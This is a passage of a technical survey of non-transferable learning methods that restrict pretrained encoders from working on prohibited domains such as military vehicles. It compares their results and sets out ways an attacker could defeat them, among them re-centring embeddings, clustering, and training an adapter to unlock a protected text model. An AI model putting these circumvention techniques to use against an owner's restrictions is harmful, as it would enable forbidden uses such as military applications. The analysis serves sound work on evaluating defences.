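On average, the method changed less than 0.08 per cent of the weights. Protection was weaker than average for some pairs of domains, mostly those that look alike. With synthetic digits authorised and house numbers prohibited, a new head on the VGG-11 encoder still reached 41.4 per cent accuracy, about four times chance. With MNIST authorised, accuracy fell to 1.19 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which is close to chance. It fell only to 32.0 per cent on EMNIST, whose 47 classes of handwritten characters resemble MNIST's handwritten digits.

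For the military vehicles, a new head scored 60.6 per cent on the original ResNet-18 encoder and 11.5 per cent on the protected one. Accuracy on the authorised data fell from 96.6 to 94.2 per cent, a drop slightly larger than the 2 per cent limit that Ding and colleagues suggest.

The researchers also tested 16 head designs on one encoder, because an attacker can choose any head. The designs had one to four layers and up to 136 million weights. None scored above 17.89 per cent on the prohibited digits, and twelve scored exactly that, which strongly suggests that those twelve gave every picture the same answer. The altered embeddings may have held no more usable information, or their scale may have kept the heads from training properly. If scale was the problem, an attacker who standardised the embeddings first might do better.

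EncoderLock trains against a head that has labels, but it should also hinder an attacker who has no labels and receives only embeddings, because that attacker can't train a better head without labels than with them. This reasoning no longer holds if the attacker can change the encoder's weights.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

SOPHON is a protection for owners who publish their weights. Deng and colleagues assume that the attacker has labelled prohibited pictures and fine-tunes the model on them, and they call their aim non-fine-tunable learning. The model should do badly on the prohibited task even after the attacker's training, ideally so badly that starting from scratch would be less work:

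$$\min_{\theta}\ -\mathbb{E}\big[L(\phi(f_\theta(x_t)))\big] + \mu\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x_s))\big]$$

In this formula, $f_\theta$ is the complete model with weights $\theta$, $\phi$ is the attacker's fine-tuning, and $\mu$ sets the importance of authorised performance. No formula gives the result of fine-tuning in advance, so SOPHON runs the fine-tuning itself. The technique comes from meta-learning, which trains a model so that a few further training steps will make it good at a new task. Deng and colleagues use it for the opposite aim, to train a model that still performs poorly on the prohibited domain after fine-tuning.

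To simulate an attack, the defender copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on prohibited data for 50 steps. The fine-tuning uses the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate and batch size drawn at random from common values, and starts either from the whole model or from the model with its last layer reset. The defender measures the copy's performance on other prohibited images after every step and adds up the 50 results. The defender then changes the original model to make this total worse for the attacker. Calculating the change exactly would require tracing its effect through all 50 steps, so the defender uses an approximation that takes less computation, applying the gradients found along the way directly to the original weights. The defender then updates the model on authorised data and repeats the cycle 800 times.

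To keep the process stable, the method replaces cross-entropy in the measurement with losses whose gradients shrink as the model gets worse. One is inverse cross-entropy, $-\log(1-p)$, which flattens out as $p$, the probability given to the right answer, approaches zero. The other pushes the model towards giving every class the same probability. It needs no labels for the measurement, though the simulated attacker still trains on labelled pictures. The choice of loss also affects what the owner can prohibit. With inverse cross-entropy and labels for race, an owner can suppress racial profiling from photographs of faces and keep other uses of the same photographs, whereas pushing towards equal probabilities suppresses every classification of faces.

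Deng and colleagues trained a model on ImageNette, which has ten easy classes of everyday photographs, with CIFAR-10 as the prohibited domain. They then fine-tuned the model for 5,000 steps, a hundred times as many as in the simulation.

| Starting point | CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.7 per cent |
| Original model | about 85 per cent |
| NTL model | 84 to 87 per cent |
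| SOPHON model | 13 to 15 per cent |

Authorised accuracy fell from 99.6 to 96.2 per cent. In these experiments the SOPHON model was a far worse starting point than random weights.

Hong and colleagues couldn't repeat this success in 2025. They used CIFAR-10 and STL with a different network, and their SOPHON model reached 69.5 per cent accuracy on the authorised data, compared with 88.2 per cent for an unprotected model. Its accuracy on the prohibited data was 24.8 per cent before any attack and 72.9 per cent after all its weights were fine-tuned on a small labelled set. The two domains share their classes in this setting, and the protection was evidently weaker from the start, so the result doesn't prove that the original model would have failed too. Hong and colleagues point out that SOPHON needs an extremely large number of training epochs and may still fail against kinds of fine-tuning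 that it didn't simulate.

### Pruning and the Fisher criterion

Ding, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Non-transferable Pruning*, also assume an attacker with open weights and labels, but they don't simulate one. They remove most of the network's weights and keep a set that suits only the authorised domain. The idea came from an experiment in which heavily pruning a network trained on USPS digits made it a worse starting point for other digit datasets, though light pruning sometimes made it a better one.

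Their loss has an authorised term, a capped penalty on prohibited answers like the one in NTL, and a new term that measures how well the encoder separates the prohibited classes. They observe that a large prohibited loss can come from features that don't distinguish the classes, or from good features attached to the wrong labels, which an attacker can put right by fine-tuning. The toy encoder with classes at 9 and 11 has the second problem. The new term, based on a classical statistical method called Fisher discriminant analysis, is

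$$R = \gamma\,\frac{\sum_c \|\bar z_c - \bar z\|}{\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \|z_i - \bar z_c\|}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, $\bar z_c$ is the average embedding of class $c$, $\bar z$ is the average of those class averages, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the term. The top of the fraction is large when the class averages lie far apart, and the bottom is large when the pictures within each class are scattered. Minimising $R$ pulls the averages together and spreads out the members.

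Unlike MMD, this criterion doesn't improve when the encoder only shifts the prohibited classes together. Moving them from 9 and 11 to 999 and 1,001 leaves $R$ unchanged, and so does squeezing them to 9.9 and 10.1 if the scatter within each class shrinks in proportion. To improve $R$, the encoder has to bring the class averages closer together relative to that scatter. The owner needs labels to compute the averages and the scatter.

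A low $R$ still doesn't guarantee that the classes have mixed. If half of one class lies at 9 and half at 11, while the other class is split between 8 and 12, both averages are 10 and $R$ is zero. A clustering algorithm would find four separate groups, and an attacker who matched each group to its class would recover every label. Ding and colleagues prove that, for two equally common classes, some network minimises the criterion and makes the classes indistinguishable, but they don't prove that every network minimising it does so.

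The pruning uses a standard optimisation method that keeps a second copy of the weights. It trains the main weights on the loss while pulling them towards the copy, shrinks small values in the copy to zero, and keeps a running record of the differences between the two. It repeats these steps until enough of the main weights are zero, up to 99 per cent by default.

To test the pruned model, Ding and colleagues fine-tune it and a model trained from scratch on different amounts of labelled prohibited data, then plot each model's accuracy against the number of images. The area between the two curves is positive if the pretrained model helps the attacker and negative if it hinders them. Over 20 pairs of digit datasets, the area was negative for 16 with pruning, but positive for all 20 with NTL and with CUTI-domain. Pruning did worst between house numbers and synthetic digits, in both directions.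 These datasets resemble each other, and EncoderLock also had difficulty with similar domains.

The method also struggled with larger photographs. When the authorised domain was ImageWoof, ten breeds of dog, and the prohibited domain was ImageNette, the pruned model still reached 68.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNette, while its accuracy on ImageWoof fell from 64.8 to 58.6 per cent. On encoders trained on unlabelled images, the method left visible clusters of prohibited classes in two of the three cases. Ding and colleagues suspect that this kind of training separates classes so strongly that the separation is hard to remove. DINOv3 and many other large image encoders were trained this way, so an owner shouldn't expect the digit results to carry over to them.

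### Does any protection simulate an attacker without labels?

None of these six methods practises against a label-free attacker.

| Method | What the owner makes worse | Attacker simulated during training |
|---|---|---|
| NTL | The head's answers; the overlap between domains | None |
| CUTI-domain | The head's answers, on prohibited pictures with and without authorised style | None |
| H-NTL | The head's answers, by tying them to style | None |
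| Supervised EncoderLock | The answers of new heads | Trains heads with labels on a frozen encoder |
| SOPHON | The answers after fine-tuning | Fine-tunes the whole model with labels |
| Non-transferable pruning | The separation of the class averages | None |

A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to late 2026 found no other published protection that does. *Patronus* (2025), which concerns text-to-image models, groups NTL and SOPHON together as "protective denial learning" and describes the attempts to resist fine-tuning as confined to simple classification. ArchLock, another method in Hong and colleagues' survey, searches for a network design that minimises the best possible result on the prohibited task, but it uses labelled data to find that result.

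The closest work is by Devalapally and colleagues, who add a form of unlearning to source-free adaptation. While a model adapts to unlabelled images from a new domain, their method generates artificial examples of the classes the model should forget and trains it to stop recognising those classes. The person who adapts the model also carries out the unlearning, so a hostile user would leave that step out.

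An owner could adapt existing methods to simulate an attacker without labels. In SOPHON's cycle, the simulated attacker would cluster the prohibited pictures, guess labels from the clusters and train its copy of the encoder on those guesses. The owner would use the true labels only to measure how well the copy learned. Clustering assigns pictures to groups abruptly, so it provides no useful gradient, but SOPHON already approximates its gradients, and EncoderLock doesn't backpropagate through the training of its heads.

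This would add little for an encoder behind an interface, because EncoderLock's labelled heads are already the stronger attack there. It could matter a good deal for open weights. Fifty steps of labelled fine-tuning produce one sequence of weights, and an attacker who clusters, re-centres the features or trains for confident answers won't follow that sequence. Subtracting 10 from the toy embeddings, for example, involves no fine-tuning.

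## Protecting an encoder when the owner too has no labels

An owner without labels can't measure how well the encoder separates tanks from lorries, and so can't use methods that rely on labels. The owner still knows which pictures come from the prohibited domain, what the model currently predicts for them, and which altered copies come from the same picture. The four methods below use only this information. Three mainly break the head that ships with the model. The fourth, unsupervised EncoderLock, is designed to degrade the embeddings for any head, and it works far better on some pairs of domains than on others.

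### UNTL moves the prohibited domain away

Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, adapted NTL to text and removed the need for prohibited labels. Their method, UNTL, protects a classifier built on BERT, a language model that turns a passage into an embedding. It minimises

$$L = L_{CE} + \beta\, L_{DC} - \lambda \min(c,\ \mathrm{MMD})$$

$L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss on labelled authorised text. The last term rewards distance between the two domains' embeddings, up to a cap $c$, as in the original NTL. $L_{DC}$ is the loss of a domain classifier, a small extra network that predicts from an embedding which domain the text came from. Training also lowers this loss, so the encoder learns to make the domains easy to tell apart. Zeng and Lu added the classifier because MMD can push the domains apart on average but leave the boundary between them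 unclear.

The UNTL experiments used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs that the model must classify by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The pairs were split into five genres (Slate articles, telephone conversations, government documents, travel writing and fiction), with about 69,000 to 74,000 training pairs each. An unprotected model trained on one genre averaged 75.0 per cent accuracy on the other four. With UNTL, accuracy on the prohibited genre fell to between 32.6 and 40.0 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, while accuracy on the authorised genre fell by about one percentage point on average. Removing MMD raised average prohibited accuracy from 35.3 to 43.1 per cent, whereas removing the domain classifier mainly hurt authorised accuracy.

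Zeng and Lu also ran the original NTL with the prohibited labels and got nearly the same results, so they conclude that the labels aren't necessary. That is true for the head that ships with the model. But the UNTL loss doesn't use the classes of the prohibited text, so the toy encoder with its classes at 9 and 11 would satisfy both the domain classifier and MMD. Zeng and Lu report that the protected model tends to give all prohibited text the same label, as the old head does in the toy example. They raise this as a measurement problem, since accuracy would look high if most prohibited examples had that label. It should also encourage an attacker to try re-centring the embeddings.

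Their theoretical argument doesn't rule this out. It starts from a standard result in domain adaptation:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(D_S, D_T) + C$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the errors of a classifier $h$ on the authorised and prohibited domains, $d$ measures the distance between the domains, and $C$ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Training increases the distance, and Zeng and Lu found that MMD rose about tenfold. But this only raises the upper limit on the error on the prohibited domain, so the error itself can stay the same.

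### Secret keys that restore access

An owner may want some customers to keep using the model on the prohibited domain. Keeping a second, unprotected model for them doubles the storage needed, so Zeng and Lu built two kinds of secret key that unlock a single model.

The prompt key is a fixed sentence that the customer puts in front of the text. Zeng and Lu used the deliberately ungrammatical "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others." During training they treat prohibited text with the key as a third domain, and replace the MMD term with

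$$\alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}(\text{keyed},\ \text{authorised}) - \min\big(c,\ \mathrm{MMD}(\text{authorised},\ \text{prohibited})\big)$$

This pulls keyed text towards the authorised text and pushes the same text without the key away.

The adapter key is a small network that the customer inserts after BERT's embedding layer, where words first become vectors. It compresses each vector, expands it again and adds the result to the original. The adapter is trained to make prohibited text resemble authorised text. To stop it from erasing the text's meaning, Zeng and Lu also require the model to correctly classify authorised text that has passed through the adapter. The adapter has about 99,000 parameters, or 0.09 per cent of BERT's 109 million.

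| Key | Prohibited accuracy without the key | With the key | Effect of the key on authorised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.0 per cent | 69.7 per cent | Falls by about 5 per cent |
| Adapter | 36.1 per cent | 74.4 per cent | Almost none |

The adapter recovers nearly all of the 75.0 per cent that an unprotected model reaches, so the protected model's later layers can still classify prohibited text well when given a suitable input. Training the adapter takes only labelled authorised text and unlabelled prohibited text. An attacker with no prohibited labels who had both kinds of text and the model's weights could freeze the model and train their own adapter. It might work less well than the owner's, because Zeng and Lu trained the model and the adapter together. Hong and colleagues record no robustness tests for UNTL in their overview, so this attack is speculative, but an owner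 should try it before publishing such a model.

### DSO trains on deliberately wrong labels

Domain specified optimization (DSO), introduced by Wang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization*, changes the model's answers and leaves the distance between domains alone. For unlabelled prohibited pictures, where the owner doesn't know the true label to raise by one, a variant called TDSO starts from the network's own guesses:

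$$L = L\big(f(x_s), y_s\big) + L\big(f(x_t),\ \hat y_t + 1\big)$$

In this formula, $f$ is the whole network, including its head, and $\hat y_t$ is the class it currently predicts for a prohibited picture. The algorithm in the paper's supplement, *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* (2023), recomputes this prediction at every step. If the network predicts 3 for a picture, it is trained to predict 4, and once it does, the target becomes 5. After the last class, the target returns to the first. The stated aim is to lower the network's confidence on prohibited pictures. As with H-NTL, training lowers both losses, so neither can grow without limit.

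On the five digit datasets, accuracy on the prohibited dataset with the network's own head was 10 per cent or lower for all 20 pairs of authorised and prohibited datasets, and accuracy on the authorised dataset hardly changed. The protection was weaker on object photographs. With CIFAR-10 authorised, accuracy on STL fell only from 76 to 39 per cent, though with STL authorised, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68 to 17 per cent.

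Wang, Chi and colleagues also varied the number of unlabelled pictures. They used a dataset of office objects, authorising the SLR photographs and prohibiting the webcam pictures. An unprotected model reached 96 per cent accuracy on the webcam pictures. Accuracy fell to 36.9 per cent when TDSO was trained on a fifth of them, to 10.3 per cent with three fifths, and to 4.8 per cent with all of them. An owner with few unlabelled pictures should therefore expect noticeably weaker protection.

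The protection may be weaker than one of the digit results suggests. With synthetic digits authorised and MNIST-M prohibited, accuracy on MNIST-M fell from 66 to 1 per cent, well below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. The network must still recognise the digits to avoid the right answer so reliably. An attacker who labelled a few examples could look for a pattern in the wrong answers and reverse it.

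Wang, Chi and colleagues anticipate something like this and reply that the owner needn't reveal the rule for choosing wrong labels and could pick them at random. Random labels also worked on the two benchmarks where they tried them. This helps only against an attacker who sees the answers but not the embeddings.

The original DSO needs no prohibited pictures. It gives extra weight to authorised pictures that are hard for the network, limits how uneven the weights can become, and uses the reweighted set as a stand-in for nearby domains. The network trains on wrong labels for that set and on correct labels for another batch of authorised pictures. A scaling factor is meant to weaken the wrong-label term when the weights are nearly even, but the paper and its appendix define this factor in opposite ways on either side of a threshold of 0.2. On digits, DSO lowered average prohibited accuracy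 by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the authorised dataset, compared with 41 to 74 for TDSO.

### MAP masks a frozen model

The owner of a trained model may no longer have its training data, for instance because of privacy rules. In *MAP*, Peng, Qu and colleagues (2024) designed a protection for this case. They freeze every weight and learn a binary mask that marks each weight to keep (1) or drop (0). They hypothesise that some weights in a trained network matter for one domain and hardly at all for another, so removing the right ones would block use on the prohibited domain while preserving performance on the authorised one.

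The source-free version of MAP has only the trained model and unlabelled prohibited images, so it needs substitutes for authorised images and prohibited labels. A generator network supplies the first by learning to turn random noise into images that the original model classifies confidently and that strongly activate its features. A second generator reproduces earlier images so that the mask doesn't fit only the latest ones. MAP uses the original model's predictions as labels for the prohibited images. When the model isn't confident about an image, MAP averages its predictions over several altered copies.

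The mask then learns to minimise

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_m(x'_s)\,\|\,p_o(x'_s)\big) - \min\big(0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(p_m(x_t)\,\|\,\hat y_t),\ 1.0\big)$$

where $p_m$ and $p_o$ are the answers of the masked and original models, $x'_s$ is a synthetic image, $x_t$ is a prohibited picture and $\hat y_t$ is its pseudo-label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. The first term keeps the masked model close to the original on the synthetic images, and the second drives it away from the pseudo-labels. Peng and colleagues chose not to push the answers towards equal probabilities, because they expected this to damage features that other domains also use.

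They tested three versions on four digit datasets. The figures are average falls relative to the original accuracy.

| Version of MAP | Data the owner needs | Fall on authorised digits | Fall on prohibited digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-available | Labelled data from both domains | −0.3 per cent (a slight gain) | 81.1 per cent |
| Source-free | Unlabelled prohibited pictures | 8.8 per cent | 35.9 per cent |
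| Data-free | None | 5.7 per cent | 20.9 per cent |

The data-free version uses another generator to vary the style of the synthetic images, in the hope that some will resemble whatever domain an attacker chooses.

Freezing the weights seems to prevent a lot of damage. NTL and CUTI-domain lost 68.9 and 87.4 per cent of their authorised accuracy when Peng and colleagues trained them on the same synthetic images. But source-free MAP gives weak protection on several dataset pairs. With MNIST authorised, accuracy on USPS fell from 96.3 to 59.9 per cent, and with MNIST-M authorised, accuracy on MNIST fell only from 97.6 to 93.3 per cent.

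Peng and colleagues score each result by dividing the relative fall in accuracy on the authorised domain by the relative fall on the prohibited domain, so a lower score is better. A method can therefore score well while barely reducing prohibited accuracy, provided authorised accuracy falls much less. Data-free MAP got its best score, 0.03, with USPS authorised and MNIST prohibited, although accuracy on MNIST fell only from 89.4 to 83.8 per cent. An owner should look at the two falls separately.

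Hong and colleagues' overview lists UNTL, DSO and MAP as methods for domains that share their classes, and it records no robustness tests for any of them. The shared classes matter a good deal for DSO and MAP because both rely on the old head's pseudo-labels. If that head was trained only on dogs, churches and petrol pumps, it might label a tank "petrol pump", and training the model to output "church" instead has little effect on whether its features separate tanks from rocket launchers. An attacker can train a new head for new classes, which Wang, Chi and colleagues overlook when they argue that such classes need no protection because a classifier does badly on them anyway.

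### Unsupervised EncoderLock

The unsupervised version of EncoderLock, from Ding and colleagues, needs no head or class names. For the prohibited domain, it reverses a loss that contrastive learning uses to train encoders on unlabelled images.

The owner takes a batch of $N$ pictures and makes an altered copy of each by cropping it, shifting its colours or blurring it. A picture and its own copy form a positive pair. A picture and the copy of a different picture form a negative pair. In its standard form, the contrastive loss is

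$$L^{cont} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\cos(z_i,\tilde z_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(z_i,\tilde z_j)/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, $\tilde z_j$ is the embedding of the copy of picture $j$, and cos is their cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the picture's own copy, so the loss is low when the encoder can match each picture to its copy among all the others.

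Ding and colleagues print the formula with the plain cosine, omitting the exponentials and the temperature. As printed, it can fail because a cosine can be negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Anyone reproducing the method should use the standard form or check the original code.

The owner computes the loss separately for authorised and prohibited pictures, and combines the two in the log-ratio penalty that the supervised version also uses:

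$$R = \log\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{L^{cont}_S}{L^{cont}_T}\right)$$

To reduce the penalty, the encoder has to keep authorised pictures distinct from one another and make prohibited ones hard to tell apart. The paper gives $\alpha$ as 1 in the discussion of how to choose it but as 10 in the list of default settings.

Suppose a batch has four pictures and the temperature is 0.38. If every picture matches its own copy exactly and is at right angles to the rest, the loss is about 0.2. If all the similarities are equal, the picture's own copy gets a quarter of the total, and the loss is log 4, or 1.386, whatever the temperature. If the authorised and prohibited losses are both 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 10, the penalty is log 11, or 2.398. When the prohibited loss rises to 1.386, the penalty falls to 0.893. With $\alpha$ at 1, the same rise would reduce the penalty from 0.693 to 0.135.

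In each round, the owner selects weights by gradient ratio, as in the supervised method, but computes the ratio from the contrastive losses. The owner then adjusts the selected weights to reduce the penalty. The default is 200 weights per round for up to 100 rounds. The supervised method also trains a new head each round to test the encoder. Ding and colleagues consider this step unnecessary here because the loss acts on the features themselves, so the changes to the encoder are not tailored to a particular head. Even without this step, the method takes longer than the supervised one. On a ResNet-18 with large photographs, a weight update took about 455 seconds per round, compared with 112 seconds for the supervised update and head training together.

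### The digit results

Ding and colleagues tested these encoders as they did the supervised ones, by training new heads on labelled prohibited data. Each cell shows percentage accuracy before and after protection, with the authorised domain in bold.

With VGG-11:

| Authorised | MNIST | USPS | SVHN | MNIST-M | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | **99.5 → 99.2** | 96.4 → 16.8 | 43.7 → 19.6 | 68.2 → 12.3 | 69.7 → 17.9 |
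| USPS | 97.7 → 45.0 | **97.9 → 96.4** | 58.2 → 9.6 | 65.2 → 13.9 | 87.1 → 12.7 |
| SVHN | 95.3 → 20.7 | 92.7 → 17.1 | **94.0 → 94.3** | 71.5 → 50.9 | 97.0 → 94.0 |
| MNIST-M | 98.9 → 40.3 | 94.7 → 30.7 | 53.8 → 34.0 | **94.2 → 93.3** | 85.9 → 55.8 |
| Synthetic | 97.1 → 76.7 | 93.6 → 86.8 | 90.4 → 75.3 | 71.5 → 27.2 | **99.8 → 99.4** |

With ResNet-18:

| Authorised | MNIST | USPS | SVHN | MNIST-M | Synthetic |
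|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | **99.5 → 98.9** | 93.8 → 10.3 | 41.5 → 11.3 | 70.0 → 32.0 | 72.5 → 16.2 |
| USPS | 95.1 → 37.7 | **96.1 → 95.0** | 33.7 → 18.2 | 55.8 → 18.7 | 61.8 → 15.2 |
| SVHN | 94.7 → 22.6 | 88.0 → 7.0 | **91.1 → 89.6** | 66.5 → 13.9 | 95.1 → 88.9 |
| MNIST-M | 98.8 → 17.9 | 92.3 → 17.1 | 48.2 → 18.2 | **91.5 → 91.0** | 78.0 → 43.8 |
| Synthetic | 96.8 → 50.1 | 91.7 → 21.7 | 86.7 → 30.9 | 68.6 → 17.7 | **99.4 → 97.8** |

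Accuracy on authorised data is largely preserved in every case, and many of the accuracies on prohibited data are close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. But on VGG-11, six of the 20 prohibited results stay above 50 per cent, and two of those hardly change. ResNet-18 is more consistent, with two results above 50 per cent, but the protection also fails there when SVHN is authorised and synthetic digits are prohibited.

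Labels would have helped most in that case. Supervised EncoderLock reduced accuracy on the synthetic digits to 15.66 per cent on VGG-11 and 10.45 per cent on ResNet-18. With labels, no pair stayed above 42 per cent on either network. Averaged over all pairs, the relative fall in accuracy on VGG-11 was 74 per cent with labels and 55 per cent without. On ResNet-18 it was 80 per cent with labels and 66 per cent without.

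Similarity between the domains is part of the explanation, as it was for the supervised method. Ding and colleagues measured dataset similarity with a separate network and found synthetic digits close to both SVHN and USPS. But the direction of transfer also matters. On VGG-11, the method almost completely blocked transfer to synthetic digits when USPS was authorised, but barely affected transfer to USPS when synthetic digits were authorised.

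Even so, acting on the features has a clear advantage over acting on the outputs. Ding and colleagues trained new heads on encoders meant to work on MNIST-M but not on USPS. Accuracy on USPS was 77.3 per cent with NTL and 90.6 per cent with CUTI-domain, although both methods had used the labels. With unsupervised EncoderLock, it was 30.7 per cent.

### Why blurring pictures need not blur classes

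The contrastive loss measures how well the encoder distinguishes individual images. An attacker wants to distinguish classes, which is easier, and an encoder that no longer distinguishes individual images can still separate classes.

If two pictures in the earlier batch of four show tanks and two show lorries, the encoder could give both tanks one embedding and both lorries another at right angles to it. Pictures of the same class would then be indistinguishable, so the loss would rise from 0.2 to about 0.76 and the penalty would fall from 2.398 to about 1.29. That is nearly three quarters of the fall from giving all four pictures the same embedding. Yet the classes would be perfectly separated, and an attacker could recover them by clustering.

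The encoder does gain more by merging the two groups, but not much in a large batch. With 256 pictures, half of them tanks, the loss is about 4.92 when each class has its own point and 5.55 when every picture has the same embedding.

A loss near the value for identical embeddings also does not guarantee safety. If the encoder places the tanks and lorries in directions 2.5 degrees apart, their cosine similarity is 0.999 and the loss for the batch of four is 1.385, almost log 4. An attacker can still separate the classes perfectly by re-centring and stretching the embeddings, as with the toy classes at 9.9 and 10.1.

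The encoder can also raise the loss by responding strongly to the alterations. If cropping a picture of a tank changes its embedding a great deal, the picture no longer matches its cropped copy. The attacker can avoid this mismatch by leaving the pictures uncropped.

These are constructed cases, and real encoders may not behave this way. But Ding and colleagues saw something similar when they plotted the embeddings with MNIST authorised and MNIST-M prohibited. The prohibited digits became more mixed over successive rounds, but small clusters of single classes remained, and they say these clusters are why new heads did better than on the supervised encoder. Small clusters also help an attacker without labels, who can run k-means with 50 groups for ten classes and name each group by looking at a few pictures. Training without a head avoids fitting the encoder to a particular head, but it also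 removes the step that would have revealed these failures.

An owner without labels could restore that step by clustering the original encoder's embeddings of the prohibited data and using the cluster numbers as stand-in classes. The owner would train new heads to predict those numbers from the protected embeddings, and would keep training the encoder until the heads failed. None of the four papers tests this, but how well it works should depend on how closely the original clusters match the true classes.

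### Choosing a method

| What the owner has and needs | Method to try | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from both domains, and an encoder that outsiders can probe | Unsupervised EncoderLock | Can leave classes separate, especially in similar domains |
| Labelled authorised pictures, unlabelled prohibited pictures of the same classes, and an interface that returns only answers | TDSO | Does not aim to stop a new head |
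| A text classifier that some customers must be able to use on prohibited text | UNTL with an adapter key | The class information remains in the model |
| A trained classifier and unlabelled prohibited pictures, but no authorised ones | Source-free MAP | Prohibited accuracy often stays high |
| Labelled authorised pictures, but no prohibited ones | DSO | Much weaker than TDSO |
| A trained classifier and no data | Data-free MAP | The weakest protection here |

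UNTL is the only one of these methods with a built-in key, but an owner can easily undo two of the others for an approved customer. EncoderLock changes at most 20,000 weights at the default settings, so an owner who records the original values can restore them. MAP leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing the mask restores the model. An owner who publishes a masked model must set the dropped weights to zero in the file itself, because anyone can remove the mask if the file contains it alongside the full weights.

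The company with 1,000 unlabelled photographs of military vehicles may do better to label them than to use unsupervised EncoderLock, the obvious choice from the table. Someone who knows the vehicles could probably label them all in a day or two, and the digit results suggest that the labels could turn a failed protection into a good one. If labelling takes a specialist, the owner could pay for a few hundred labels and reserve them for testing, because a low contrastive penalty is poor evidence that the classes have mixed.

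## Protecting against a domain known only by description

An owner whose policy forbids military use may have no pictures of military vehicles to train against. The owner can create substitutes in two ways. Ding and colleagues generate pictures of the forbidden theme. An older approach, source-only non-transferable learning, distorts the authorised data and trains the model to fail on the distorted versions, in the hope that it will also fail on every other domain.

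### Turning a phrase into a training set

Ding and colleagues call their method zero-shot EncoderLock, because the owner starts with no examples. In their experiment it works as follows:

1. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, expands the theme into ten short descriptions, or prompts.
2. Stable Diffusion, a model that draws images from text, produces 1,000 pictures from the prompts.
3. A separate pretrained encoder embeds the pictures, and the owner computes how similar each prompt's pictures are to every other prompt's.
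4. GPT-4 receives these similarity scores and rewrites the prompts that gave similar pictures.
5. The cycle repeats until every pair of prompts has a low score or the scores stop falling.
6. The last batch of pictures goes into unsupervised EncoderLock, whose contrastive loss makes them hard for the encoder to tell apart.

GPT-4's first list included "antique cannon, ceremonial use" and "futuristic tank, stealth design". The pictures for these two prompts scored as similar because both showed a barrel. The corresponding prompts in the final list are "Artillery System, Classic Aesthetics" and "Armored Ground Vehicle, Modern Combat". The prompts are meant to cover the domain broadly, since ten prompts that all produce barrels would train the encoder to ignore little besides barrels.

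Prompts score higher for being different, but nothing in the procedure keeps them on the theme. "Armored medical evacuation vehicle, red cross" turned into "Field Support Unit, Healthcare", and a nuclear submarine became "Deep Sea Explorer, Nuclear Propulsion". An image generator could easily draw a clinic or a research vessel from those words, and the owner would then suppress features unrelated to the policy. Reading the ten prompts and looking at some of the pictures would catch most of these cases.

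*Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) makes a similar substitution in machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training data from a model. When privacy rules prevent access to that data, synthetic samples replace real examples of the classes to be forgotten. The model there has been trained on those classes, whereas an encoder trained on everyday photographs may have had no tanks in its training data, so its owner relies entirely on the image generator's depiction of them.

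### The military-vehicle experiment

Ding and colleagues tested all their methods on a ResNet-18 encoder, with ImageNette as the authorised domain and real photographs of military vehicles as the prohibited one. They protected the encoder in five ways, then froze it and trained new heads on labelled photographs.

| Protection | Prohibited accuracy (per cent) | Authorised accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
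| None | 60.55 | 96.59 |
| Supervised, real labelled pictures | 11.48 | 94.17 |
| Unsupervised, real unlabelled pictures | 18.34 | 93.43 |
| Zero-shot, refined prompts | 23.69 | 92.86 |
| Zero-shot, GPT-4's first prompts | 38.61 | Above 92.86 |
| Zero-shot, hand-written prompts | 41.81 | Above 92.86 |

Synthetic images generated from refined prompts reduced accuracy on the prohibited domain by 37 points, compared with 42 for real unlabelled images. That is a good result for an owner who started with only a two-word description. Refining the prompts seems to be the main reason the synthetic images worked nearly as well as real ones, because GPT-4's first prompts reduced accuracy by only 22 points.

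The hand-written prompts did surprisingly poorly, given that military enthusiasts wrote them and they list ten plausible land vehicles, such as "Tank", "Self-propelled Artillery" and "Armored Personnel Carrier". GPT-4's first list did slightly better, even though it included a stealth bomber and a "cyberpunk hoverbike". Ding and colleagues say that neither set was general enough to describe the whole domain. The contrastive loss may also contribute. It suppresses whatever distinguishes the training pictures from one another, so it has less to suppress if the generator draws ten kinds of armoured vehicle in much the same way. Variety may then matter more than expertise, though three sets of prompts on one theme are weak evidence.

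All three stronger protections exceed the 2 per cent limit on lost authorised accuracy, with relative falls of 2.5 per cent with labels, 3.3 per cent with real unlabelled pictures and 3.9 per cent with refined prompts. Ding and colleagues compare probing with training from scratch only for supervised EncoderLock on digits, so it is unclear whether 23.69 per cent is low enough.

They also tried applying only a random subset of the weight changes. Prohibited accuracy fell steadily as they applied more. Authorised accuracy was lowest, and varied most between runs, when they applied about half of the changes, and it recovered when they applied all of them. So if the full protection lowers authorised accuracy too much, an owner can't reduce that loss by undoing a random half of the changes.

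### Rifles suffer more than lorries

Among the three admissible domains, all five protections did the most damage to the computer-game weapons. The effect on ordinary vehicles was small, about the same as on animals, though one might expect it to be the largest.

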